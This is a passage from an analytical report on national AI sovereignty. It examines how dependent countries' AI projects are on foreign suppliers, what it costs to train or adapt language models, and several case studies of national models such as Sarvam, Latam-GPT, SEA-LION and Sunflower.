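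More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. CNAS's definition of "partner" includes any company whose technology the project could not do without, such as a chip designer, a cloud company or the developer of a base model.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. The rise may reflect less disclosure about suppliers rather than more independence. The Cape Town initiative, for example, has not disclosed what chips it will use, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China that is free of American technology in the near term. The 37% is best read as an upper limit on the share of projects that are independent of foreign suppliers, and the true share is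 probably much lower.

National AI strategies are even weaker evidence. CNAS accepts an official strategy as documentation for a project only if the strategy names the project and is accompanied by a real contribution. At the end of 2025, Kenya, for example, had a detailed strategy with a target for new data centres, but no computing project that met the criteria, since CNAS counted none in Sub-Saharan Africa before 2026. ITWeb Africa reports that Kenya has since consulted the public on a second document, a draft AI policy.

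A strategy is easy to produce, so countries tend to have one whether or not they have capacity. Suppose 20 of 100 hypothetical countries have a working national AI computing facility, and 16 of those 20 have published a strategy. If 44 of the other 80 have also published one, then 60 countries have strategies and 16 of those 60 have facilities. Learning that a country has a strategy raises the chance that it has a facility only from 20% to 27%. A count of national strategies is useful for tracking political interest, but a forecaster should put much more weight on a funded contract or a list of current users.

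### Which open models countries build on

About 63 of the projects in the index involve models, and 25 of those disclose that they started from an existing one. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25, or 56%, but those 14 are only 22% of all the model projects, because the projects outside the 25 either trained from scratch or kept their base private. France's Mistral and Google's Gemma are tied for second, and about three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Some projects use more than one base and count under each.

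Chinese models were largely absent from national projects before 2025 and now appear in six countries. Egypt, Thailand and Uganda use Alibaba's Qwen, as do high-income Singapore and the UAE. Kazakhstan built its national model, AlemLLM, with technical support from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a base model that 01.AI has not released publicly. This probably makes Kazakhstan more dependent on its supplier than the countries using Qwen, because it could not get another copy of the base model or a successor without 01.AI's cooperation.

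The CNAS data show which base models projects chose when they began, which may have been two years ago. Llama leads partly because there were fewer strong alternatives in 2023 and 2024. The base models of projects launched in the past year are a better guide than the total to which country's models a government will adapt next, though they don't show how many people use the finished models.

Download counts are more current and much easier to misread. Hugging Face publishes a count for each model, and researchers can add these up by the developer's nationality. The totals show which countries' models are downloaded most worldwide, but not where the downloads went or whether anyone used the models afterwards.

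The invented tax authority from the previous section downloaded its translation model once and answers 300,000 requests a month with it. Meanwhile, a software company runs an automated test that downloads a small model 50 times a day. The company adds about 1,500 downloads a month without serving any member of the public, while the authority adds none. This is especially likely to inflate the download counts of small models, because test systems and hobbyists can run them cheaply. Counts can also be too low. If a government downloads a version of Qwen that another group has adapted and renamed, the download may not count towards Qwen.

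Data from API routers measures actual use more closely. A router, such as OpenRouter, gives developers one account for many companies' models and passes each request to the model they choose. Routers charge by the token, so they record how much text each model handles, and their data can show a shift from American to Chinese models within weeks.

However, its customers are unusual. A large company or a ministry normally has a direct contract with a provider or a cloud company, so its requests never pass through a router. Requests to a model that an organisation runs on its own servers don't appear in the data either. Token counts also give more weight to some kinds of work than others. If a coding agent uses two million tokens on one job and a farmer's question about maize uses a thousand, the job counts as much as 2,000 such questions.

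A user who reaches an open-weight model through a router still depends on the company whose machines run it, on the router and on the payment system connecting them. A rise in router traffic to open models shows that developers find them good enough, which helps a forecaster judge whether a fallback would be acceptable, but it does not show that any country has one. To have a fallback, a country needs a copy of the weights on a server that would keep running if those services were cut off, with enough capacity for the people who need it.

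### Dependence profiles for South Africa and Kenya

The table compares figures for South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, and Kenya, a lower-middle-income one. "Unknown" means that none of the datasets described above has the figure.

| Measure | South Africa | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using generative AI, first quarter of 2026 (Microsoft) | 23.1% | 8.7% |
| Change since the first half of 2025 | Up 3.8 points | Up 0.9 points |
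| Internet users who used ChatGPT in a month, 2025 (Switch TV) | Unknown | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek's market share | Unknown; use across Africa is two to four times that in other regions | Unknown; use across Africa is two to four times that in other regions |
| Government-backed AI computing (CNAS) | One project in Cape Town, about $4.2 million, in development; any others unknown | None by the end of 2025; unknown since |
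| National model project built on a Chinese model (CNAS) | None identified | None identified |
| National model project built on an American model | Unknown | Unknown |
| Share of government AI requests that go to American companies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fallback share | Unknown | Unknown |
| Replacement time | Unknown | Unknown |

By Microsoft's figures, the share of people who use AI is more than twice as high in South Africa as in Kenya and is growing faster, so a general cut-off would affect a larger share of South Africans. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since Kenyan survey data suggest that Microsoft's estimate for Kenya is too low. South Africa's computing project does little to offset the exposure for now, and should add nothing to the government's current fallback share, because it is unfinished and its first hundred or so users will be in higher education and research.

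The bottom three rows matter most and are empty for both countries. Filling them in for one ministry at a time would take fairly little work. A month of server logs would show the share of requests going to each company, and an inventory of local servers would show how many of those requests the ministry could handle itself. Staff could then grade a few hundred answers from a model running on those servers to see how many are acceptable.

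Until someone does this, a forecaster has to work with upper limits on the fallback share. Suppose a Kenyan ministry sends a million requests a month, all to American models, and its own servers could answer 100,000. Its fallback share cannot be above 10%, however good the local model is. If half of the local answers would be acceptable, the share is 5%. If the ministry has no servers of its own and no account with a non-American provider, the share is zero, and a forecast for 2029 depends mainly on whether it will have bought either by then.

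## Pricing a domestic model trained from scratch

Published figures for training a national model range from a few million dollars to several hundred million. Much of the spread arises because some cover the computing for a single successful training run, while others cover a whole company or national programme. The computing is the easiest part to estimate, and it takes three steps once the model's size and the amount of text it learns from are known.

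### From model size to a bill

The first step is to count arithmetic operations:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens.

For each token, every weight in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to correct it. The word "active" matters because many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them at a time. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about

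6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

This estimate is slightly too low because the formula omits the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

The second step converts operations into GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour):

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600).

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 2,000 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision (one byte per number) and about half that at 16-bit precision. Utilisation, the share of the peak that a real job achieves, is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

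The third step is to choose between renting and buying chips. Renting costs the number of GPU-hours times the hourly price. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) uses $2.00 an hour, close to the median on-demand price that year for the chip in its experiments. A buyer divides the GPU-hours by the length of the run to get the number of chips, then multiplies by the price of a chip, including its share of servers and networking. Doubling the length of the run halves the purchase bill but doesn't change the rental bill.

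Buying and installing a chip for $42,900 costs as much as renting one for 21,450 hours at $2 an hour, or about two and a half years of continuous use, before the buyer pays for electricity, a building and technicians. Renting is therefore much cheaper for a government that wants one model and has no other use for the chips, but a foreign cloud company could stop the training run halfway.

### The Brazil and Mexico estimate

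*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate for middle-income countries. It examines whether Brazil or Mexico could train a model that is useful for education, legal work and administration, even if it doesn't match frontier models. It uses DeepSeek-V3 as the benchmark, rounds that model's training compute to 3 × 10^24 operations, and assumes that the country buys its chips.

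The study compares the H100 with the older A100, and a 90-day run with a 150-day run. It prices an H100 at $33,000 and an A100 at $12,000, and adds 30% for the rest of the system. It assumes both chips run at 55.2% of their peak speed, using the 8-bit peak for the H100 and the 16-bit peak for the A100.

| Chip and schedule | Chips needed, by the study's formula | Published total, including electricity |
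|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | 350 | $13.9 million |
| H100, 150 days | 210 | $8.4 million |
| A100, 90 days | 2,240 | $32.5 to $32.6 million |
| A100, 150 days | 1,340 | $19.6 to $19.7 million |

Electricity accounts for at most $0.4 million of the total. Malagon and colleagues compare these costs with a ceiling of $52 million, based on the first-year investment in a Mexican public internet programme. They find that all four options fall below this ceiling and conclude that training is affordable for both countries, preferably on H100s.

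The calculations contain some minor errors. The text gives about 350 H100s for a 150-day run, but the formula gives that number for 90 days. The published hardware costs are about 8% lower than the formula implies. According to the study, Brazil's 16% import duty on chips also adds millions of dollars, but the results don't reflect it. Brazil's hardware bill for the 90-day H100 run is $13.78 million, slightly less than duty-free Mexico's $13.82 million. With the duty, it should be about $16 million.

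Correcting all of these would raise the estimates by about a quarter at most. The assumption about chip speed matters far more.

### Checking the speed against finished runs

At 55.2% of its 8-bit peak, an H100 would perform 1,104 trillion useful operations a second, and the whole run would take about 755,000 GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the actual total as 2.788 million GPU-hours, 3.7 times as many. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same 8-bit peak speed.

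DeepSeek's training speed was normal. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict that the same model would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Other published runs performed a similar number of operations per GPU-hour. The table uses the 8-bit peak speed for every run, whatever precision the developer used. That peak is nearly the same for the H100, H200 and H800.

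| Model | Active weights | Tokens | GPU-hours | Trillion operations a second per chip | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.79 million | 327 | 16% |
| A.X K1 (South Korea, high-income) | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 to 2.7 million | 204 to 307 | 10 to 15% |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland, high-income) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 million | 292 | 15% |
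| Olmo 3.1 (United States, high-income) | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.38 million | 236 | 12% |
| Brazil and Mexico study | 3 × 10^24 operations in total | | 0.75 million | 1,104 | 55% |

The Swiss and American figures come from a compilation by Lu and colleagues.

A.X K1 is the most useful comparison for a government, because SK Telecom built it in about four months for a South Korean state programme and explained what went wrong. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the engineers planned for 384 trillion operations a second per chip, or 19% of peak, on 1,024 H200s. Their first configuration reached only 95 trillion. They raised this to 302 trillion, partly by changing how they split the model across chips and switching to 8-bit arithmetic. That was still below the plan, so they expanded to 1,536 chips "after several days" of a run that lasted about 73 days.

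The table gives a range for A.X K1 because the number of chips changed during training. The larger cluster did most of the training, so the average was probably about 11% of peak. Its developer, a telecoms company with its own AI researchers, needed 50% more chips than planned, so a first-time national team should assume no more than 10 to 15% of peak in its budget until it has tested its own cluster.

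Malagon and colleagues cite a 2022 compilation of training runs for their 55% utilisation rate. Two years later, DeepSeek described its model as the first to prove that 8-bit training works at very large scale. The study has therefore probably applied a rate from 16-bit training to the chip's peak 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek reached only about 33% utilisation even when measured against the 16-bit peak.

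With DeepSeek's actual GPU-hours and the study's own prices, the results change considerably:

- A 90-day run needs about 1,290 H100s, which cost $55 million. That is above the $52 million ceiling, and Brazil's duty would raise it to $64 million.
- A 150-day run needs about 775 H100s, which cost $33 million, or $39 million with the duty.
- If the country's engineers reached only 10% of peak, the 150-day run would cost about $54 million before duty.

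A smaller training set would lower the cost. The study describes its model as trained on 10 trillion tokens, but its operation count is close to DeepSeek's for 14.8 trillion. Training on 10 trillion tokens at DeepSeek's speed would cost about $37 million over 90 days.

The correction strengthens the study's argument for longer training periods. The 150-day cluster would need fewer chips and draw about 0.7 megawatts, compared with 1.2 for the 90-day cluster. Malagon and colleagues put the practical limit for a site without extra permits or grid work at 1 megawatt.

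The study's conclusion that newer chips are cheaper is less certain. It estimates that H100s would cost less than half as much as A100s for the same job because it assumes they are 6.4 times as fast. At 55% utilisation, A100s would do DeepSeek's training in 90 days for about $38 million, less than the corrected H100 figure. At 33%, they would cost about $64 million. Which chip is cheaper therefore depends on the utilisation a particular team can achieve with each, and the study has no measurements of that.

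The ceiling is a rough test of affordability. Malagon and colleagues report that the same Mexican internet programme later received about $700 million a year. A $55 million cluster would be a small part of that budget, and the country would still own the chips after the training run.

### What the price of one run leaves out

DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It doesn't include the price of buying the 2,048-chip cluster used for the run, which would cost about $88 million at the prices in the Brazil and Mexico study. According to DeepSeek's report, the figure also excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data.

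Experiments and failed runs can cost more than the final run. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run. That would raise DeepSeek's $5.6 million to between $6.7 million and $22 million. A new team on unfamiliar hardware would probably fall towards the top of that range. NVIDIA, which sells chips and software to the Indian company Sarvam, reports that Sarvam's early clusters were unreliable during month-long runs and put data at risk.

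Later training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and reasons through problems. DeepSeek-V3 needed only 5,000 GPU-hours for this stage, at a cost of $10,000, partly because it learned from another DeepSeek model that could already reason. Developers who train reasoning directly use far more GPU time. According to Lu and colleagues' compilation, the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 took about 258,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000, for reasoning training alone.

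Data can be expensive even though much of the web is free to read. Singapore's SEA-LION team had to send people to interview farmers and migrant workers because the material it needed was not online. Copyright lawsuits also led data owners to ask for higher prices. The Swiss Apertus team used only public data, but had to filter it heavily to comply with its own rules on what it could use.

Staff costs are harder to estimate. Engineers who have trained very large models are scarce, and Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead designer can delay a frontier project by months or years. They suggest using the market value of a company that has built a comparable model as an order-of-magnitude guide to the budget. That figure is probably much too high for a government, because a company's value also reflects its customer base and investors' hopes for future products.

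A country also needs replacement models. SK Telecom followed A.X K1 within about eight months with a successor that has 688 billion weights (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). A replacement may reuse little of the old model. Solar Open 2, another South Korean model, took only about 2.3% of its weights from its predecessor (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

The table gives an illustrative budget for a country that rents chips, trains a model of DeepSeek-V3's size over two years, and replaces it with one of the same size in the third year. The staff and data figures are invented. The low case has 50 people at $100,000 a year each, and the high case has 150 people at $200,000.

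| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, experiments and failed runs | $6.7 million | $22.3 million |
| Reasoning training | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Data | $2 million | $20 million |
| Staff for two years | $10 million | $60 million |
| First model | $19 million | $103 million |
| Replacement: computing and a third year of staff | $12 million | $53 million |
| Three-year programme | $31 million | $156 million |

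The final training run accounts for 18% of the three-year cost in the low case and less than 4% in the high case. Staff costs vary most, so a forecaster who wants a better estimate should find out how many people the programme will employ before refining the price of chips. The budget does not cover running the finished model for the public.

### What India and Brazil have committed

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes the best-documented case from a middle-income country: two mixture-of-experts models that the company trained from scratch in India, on chips from the government's IndiaAI programme. The smaller model uses 2.4 billion weights per token and was trained on 16 trillion tokens. The larger uses about 10 billion and was trained on 12 trillion. The formula gives 9.5 × 10^23 operations for the pair, which would take about 880,000 GPU-hours at 15% of H100 peak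 speed and cost less than $2 million in rent.

*Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026) puts the company's fundraising for the year at $345 million, nearly 200 times the estimated rent. Investors are also paying for products, speech models, servers and future training, so this is not the cost of the two models. It does show that a well-funded company was behind the inexpensive training run.

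The Indian government's contribution lies somewhere in between. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the state will receive a stake in return for subsidised computing, linked to a funding round that values the company at $1.5 billion. A 1-2% stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. If that is roughly what the subsidy was worth, it covered many times the computing used in the two final runs, which would be consistent with heavy spending on experiments and other models.

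BharatGen, India's other main national model project, is harder to price. Joshi lists it with Sarvam among the country's heavy investments in language models but gives no budget. Sarvam's fundraising would be a poor substitute, since much of that money supports a commercial business. BharatGen's Param2 model appeared alongside Sarvam's at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026. A forecaster could better estimate its cost by applying the formula to its active weights and training tokens, then adding staff, data and experiments as in the table above.

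Both projects benefit from a large public pool of chips, which most lower-income countries lack. Joshi counts 38,000 GPUs in the IndiaAI facility in early 2026. A country without such a pool of chips must rent or buy them at market prices.

*Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Brazil's government has committed $4.2 billion to AI, including $200 million for a national language model. The $200 million is 14 to 25 times the feasibility study's H100 estimate and above the high case in the illustrative budget, although it has been committed, not necessarily spent. Das and the Brazilian figure both suggest that a government planning a lasting programme should expect to spend tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, even when each final run costs less than $10 million.

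### What the models can do

More countries are accepting that cost. CNAS counts 21 national projects that were training models from scratch in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. CNAS says these make up about 40% of all national model projects, though 21 of the roughly 63 in its index is closer to a third. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion weights, and all of them are far behind the frontier.

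How Sarvam's larger model compares with its peers depends heavily on the test. The company reports that the model matches or beats most others of its class. An outside evaluation, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), gives it 18 points on a general index, against 23 for the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models of similar total size. On a hard test of coding and computer use, it scored 1.5%, while GLM-4.5-Air scored 20.5%. It also tended to give false answers when it should have declined to answer, which would be a serious fault in a tax or health service.

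The model did beat GLM-4.5-Air on a group of tests that involve carrying out tasks with tools. It also scored more than twice as high as Sarvam's previous model, which the company had adapted from a French one.

The case for Sarvam's models rests mainly on their performance in Indian languages, and the evidence for that comes from the company. Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages, in both native and Latin script, and used Google's Gemini 3 to compare answers from different models. Its larger model won 90% of the comparisons on average. This is encouraging, but Sarvam designed the test and an AI model judged it. The criteria included fluency and correct script, so the win rate doesn't show how often the answers were right. A government should have native speakers mark the model's answers to its own questions before counting the model as part of a fallback.

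South Korea's models also do best on Korean tasks, though not consistently. In SK Telecom's own tests, A.X K1 beat DeepSeek-V3.1 on a Korean knowledge exam, 80.2 to 76.5, but scored 48.8 to DeepSeek's 59.7 on a test of Korean linguistic understanding. Solar Open 2 is a stronger example, since its developers report that it roughly equals DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Korean office work at less than a sixth of the size. It scored 86.8 on that test and the previous version scored 3.4, so a country that had stopped after its first model would have had almost nothing usable for such work.

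A weaker model can still be worth having when data must stay on site. CNAS reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and that the adapted model beat Meta's Llama Scout at the task.

### Whether to build one

Building a model gives a government control over every stage and also develops skills. Lu and colleagues point out that people learn to train models largely by doing it, so a country that waits may find it harder to catch up even as computing gets cheaper. CNAS reports that fear of being cut off by foreign providers is driving more countries to train from scratch.

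That fear is a good reason to run a model domestically but a weak reason to train one from scratch, because a downloaded open-weight model would also survive a cut-off and, judging by Sarvam's outside scores, may well give better answers. Training a domestic model raises the fallback share only if it can handle requests that no available open model can, most likely in a neglected language. In the hypothetical tax authority, a shortage of servers limited the chatbot's fallback, so a new model would not have helped.

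Sarvam now plans to serve other developers' open models. The plan caused a dispute in November 2026 because some of the models are Chinese and Sarvam had received preferential access to public GPUs. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, who describe the dispute in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, consider the criticism legitimate but blame the government more for backing a few champions without building an industry around them. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reports that the government denied any misuse of its support, and that Sarvam says its commercial platform runs on privately funded chips. The plan suggests that Sarvam expects Indian customers to want foreign models as well as its own.

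The other objection is money. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warns that many poorer governments already have high public debt and that the full budget cost of AI industrial policy is often poorly measured. The programme would also have to keep spending as the frontier moves. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in leading-edge costs at two to three and a half times a year. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that Sarvam has already announced plans for a model with more than a trillion weights.

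The argument for training a domestic model from scratch would become much stronger if the leading developers stopped publishing weights, or published them only under licences that governments could not accept. Singapore faced a similar licensing problem in 2022 and 2023. The licence for Meta's first Llama model barred commercial use, so the SEA-LION team trained its own models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. When better models with looser licences appeared, the team switched to adapting them.

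A country can prepare for that possibility without paying for a full programme. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^22 operations. Even at 10% of H100 peak speed, that is 25,000 GPU-hours, or about $50,000 in rent. The model would be of little use to the public, and salaries would cost far more than the chips. But the team would learn how fast its cluster runs in practice, how much usable text exists in its languages and which skills it lacks, which it would need to know before pricing a larger model.

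## Pricing the adaptation of an open-weight model

A country that adapts an open-weight model pays only for the training it adds. The formula for training from scratch also gives this smaller bill. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion more tokens takes

6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 operations.

At 40% of its 16-bit peak speed, an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second. The job would take roughly 13,500 GPU-hours and cost about $34,000 at $2.50 an hour. The 40% figure is slightly optimistic. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 to 34% when adapting models to 20 African languages, which would put the cost at $40,000 to $44,000. A first-time team that reached only 20% would pay $67,000.

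Woodward and Rogoyski give a far higher estimate, single-digit millions of dollars, for a regional model such as SEA-LION. The difference comes from the work before and after the training run.

### Choosing a base model

The base model's licence comes first, because it binds every model built on that base. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model coordinated by Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, and under its model card on Hugging Face, Meta's licence applies to every hospital or ministry that uses it. That licence permits commercial use but bans certain uses and requires adapted models to carry the Llama name. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. The Apache 2.0 licence requires little more than keeping the legal notices. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-32B* (2025) lists that licence for a Ugandan model adapted from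 Alibaba's Qwen 3.

The size of model to adapt depends on the servers the country will have. Latam-GPT's 70 billion weights need about 140 gigabytes of memory, so storing them takes two 80-gigabyte chips, and answering requests takes more memory. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model need 64 gigabytes, which fits on one chip.

A base model's score in the local language is a poor guide to how well the model will adapt. Yu and colleagues measured average scores of 33.5 for Qwen 3 8B and 54.8 for Google's larger Gemma 3 12B across seven African-language tests. After the same training, Qwen scored 59.1 and Gemma 58.8. Yu and colleagues conclude that general ability matters more than prior exposure to the languages. The safest approach is to adapt several small candidates first. By the formula, one trial of a 4-billion-parameter model on the study's 26 billion tokens takes about 550 GPU-hours,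 or $1,400.

The developer's nationality can matter too. Customers may object to a Chinese base model, as some did in the dispute over Sarvam, and governments could restrict open weights by law.

### Counting tokens

Before a model processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed list, the vocabulary. A common English word is usually one piece, but a word in a neglected language may break into many. A team can test a base model by running its tokenizer on a few thousand sentences in the local language and counting the pieces, which takes minutes on a laptop.

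Skipping this test can be expensive. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's report on its newest models, describes a move to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as the base. Nemotron's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did. A Khmer file that took 20,000 tokens would now take about 100,000, so each query about it would cost roughly five times as much. AI Singapore found that more training text could not fully make up for this. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a Hebrew model from high-income Israel, reports avoiding the problem by choosing only bases that encoded Hebrew efficiently.

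The usual remedy is to extend the vocabulary. A model stores a row of numbers for each token in an input table, and often another in an output table. If the model has both tables and each row has 5,000 numbers, 20,000 new tokens add 200 million weights, less than 1% of a 32-billion-parameter model. This takes little extra computing, but the new rows start without learned meaning. If the team has too little local text to train them, the model can end up worse at the language than before. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's vocabulary and left this work for later.

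### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains the model further on next-token prediction, using mostly local text. The first difficulty is finding enough of that text. Yu and colleagues gathered about 19 billion tokens from three public collections for the 20 African languages with the most text, including 2.9 billion in Swahili but only 92 million in Tswana. A 100-billion-token run for these languages would have to consist mostly of repeated text, machine translations and text in other languages.

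The other difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as its weights adjust to the new text. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on ordinary text alone, its African-language translation improved greatly, but its maths score fell from 24.1 to 23.8 and its general knowledge score from 48.2 to 46.7. Adding code, maths and machine-translated material raised maths to 30.9 and general knowledge to 48.5. However, Llama 3.1 8B still lost 11% of its English score when trained on the same mixture, while Qwen 3 8B lost nothing.

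The model also forgets if the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, is too high, and it learns little if the rate is too low. *Latam GPT* (Florez, 2026), a set of slides by the project's pretraining lead, shows accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, falling from 73% to 63%. The team then compared several learning rates and mixed science and maths text back in. Each comparison needs another run, so a budget for one run is too small.

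### Instruction tuning and evaluation

After continued pretraining, the model still has to learn to answer requests. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sunbird AI did this for about 40 Ugandan languages. Sunbird first trained the model on example requests and answers. The model translated well but repeated itself endlessly and made up facts, so Sunbird trained it again on pairs of good and bad answers to the same request. Volunteers who spoke the languages then tried to make it fail. They found that it didn't understand slang, answered questions about things that don't exist, and sometimes replied in Acholi to people who had written in the related language Dhopadhola.

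Computing was a tiny part of that project. Continued pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter version took eight hours on eight H200 chips, which comes to about $160 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The labour went into the data, for which the team scanned out-of-print books, transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station and paid for professional translations.

Its test set has 100 sentences about everyday situations, such as banking and obstetric advice, in each of 31 languages. At an assumed 15 words a sentence and 10 cents a word, translating all 3,100 would cost less than $5,000, which is little to pay to learn whether the model works. CENIA released Latam-GPT's weights in June 2026 without any test results, so users could not tell what the adaptation had improved or made worse.

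### Where the millions go

The table gives the costs of a national project built around the 32-billion-parameter run. All entries below the first row are invented, except the cost of local text, which is based on the $250,000 maximum grant reported in Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for Lingua Africa* (2026), an account of a programme for African-language data and models.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
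|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 13,500 GPU-hours at $2.50 | $34,000 |
| Trials, failed runs and instruction tuning | Three times the final run | $100,000 |
| Local text | Two collections at $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Example requests and answers | 20,000 at $15 | $300,000 |
| Tests, and native speakers to mark them | | $100,000 |
| Staff | 12 people for 18 months at $80,000 a year | $1,440,000 |
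| Total | | $2.5 million |

The final run accounts for just over 1% of the total cost. If the engineers achieved only half the planned speed, the project would cost about 5% more, whereas a year's delay would add nearly $1 million in salaries.

Published figures that are much lower usually leave out labour. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports spending about $13,900 on computing and paid services for two Tamil models, one trained from scratch and one adapted from Gemma. This excludes the team's time, its electricity and the machines it already owned. The adapted model gave good answers to more everyday questions than the one trained from scratch, but the two differed in too many ways to identify the reason.

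### Five adapted models

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the most expensive of the five projects below, a professional model that Thomson Reuters released in August 2026. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes the one that was probably cheapest to train, a translation model that a local company adapted for a Swiss canton. Each row uses a different test, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

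| Model | Base | Published cost or computing | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | $550,000 | 37.6 on regional knowledge, 61.5 on a Spanish academic exam | 39.5 and 45.8 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, larger version | Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | About 8,700 H200-hours | 49.3 on Southeast Asian tests | 63.4 |
| Sunflower 32B | Qwen 3 32B | 64 H200-hours for continued pretraining | 0.19 on translation | 0.40 |
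| Thomson 1.0 Large | Qwen3.5-397B | About $40 million, including a final run under $450,000 | 73.0 on mostly professional tests | 78.5 |
| Ticino's translator | Apertus 8B | Not given | 90% on translation | 94% |

**Latam-GPT** got the least from its training. bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reports that CENIA and a regional development bank paid the $550,000, and that the first version ran on Amazon's cloud. More than 75 institutions helped gather the data, and that sum probably excludes much of their staff time. Later versions are due to use a $4.5 million supercomputer in northern Chile.

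Florez puts the main run, on about 300 billion tokens, at $360,000 and six days on 128 H200s. The cost is plausible, but six days is implausibly short. Those chips would need more than eleven days even at full 16-bit speed, and about a month at 40% utilisation.

The test scores come from an independent evaluation, *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*. Its "before" column shows scores for Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama, so the comparison covers both stages of CENIA's training. The 1.9-point gain in regional knowledge is small but real, since the test has more than 100,000 questions, though CENIA designed the test. On a second regional test with 500 questions, the 2.6-point gain could be chance. The loss on the Spanish academic exam is much larger, at nearly 16 points. Forgetting is the most likely cause, but nobody can confirm that until CENIA publishes the weights from before instruction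 tuning.

**SEA-LION** made large gains in languages that its base model handled badly. The larger version's score rose from 21.8 to 56.4 in Tamil and from 5.0 to 31.4 in Burmese, but only from 70.8 to 73.1 in Indonesian. The smaller version's overall score rose less, from 46.9 to 51.6, and its score for knowledge in Vietnamese fell from 63.3 to 55.5. The chips and hours listed for both versions add up to about 13,200 GPU-hours, which would cost about $33,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

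AI Singapore had previously adapted Llama and Gemma, so a team with its own data and tests can evidently leave a supplier. But the newest version of SEA-LION relies heavily on Nvidia, which supplied the base model, the software for continued pretraining and the larger "teacher" model that corrected SEA-LION's answers during tuning.

**Thomson** is the best evidence that adaptation can improve a strong model without damaging much else. A team of at most 36 engineers and scientists, using up to 368 Nvidia B200 chips, raised the average score by 5.5 points in three months. The largest losses were in robustness, one of the report's safety measures, which fell from 66.7 to 60.3, and in coding, which fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Chen and colleagues present the method as a blueprint for other institutions, and the small size of the final run supports that claim. But most of the $40 million went on research,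 engineering and experiments over a longer period, and the company already owned large legal and news databases, for which a lower-income government would have to find equivalents.

**Ticino** wanted a model for a much narrower task, translating between Italian, German, French and other languages. Privacy rules limit what its staff can send to online services. The company Artificialy trained the 8-billion-parameter Apertus on translations in several stages, ending with human-translated examples and feedback from people. In Artificialy's own tests, the tuned model beat both the untuned 70-billion-parameter Apertus, at 92%, and Meta's Llama Scout, at 91.4%. It runs on chips in the canton's data centre, and about 100 employees were due to try it first. Ticino is rich, but many poorer administrations could also afford an 8-billion-parameter model.

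### How adapted models compare with the frontier

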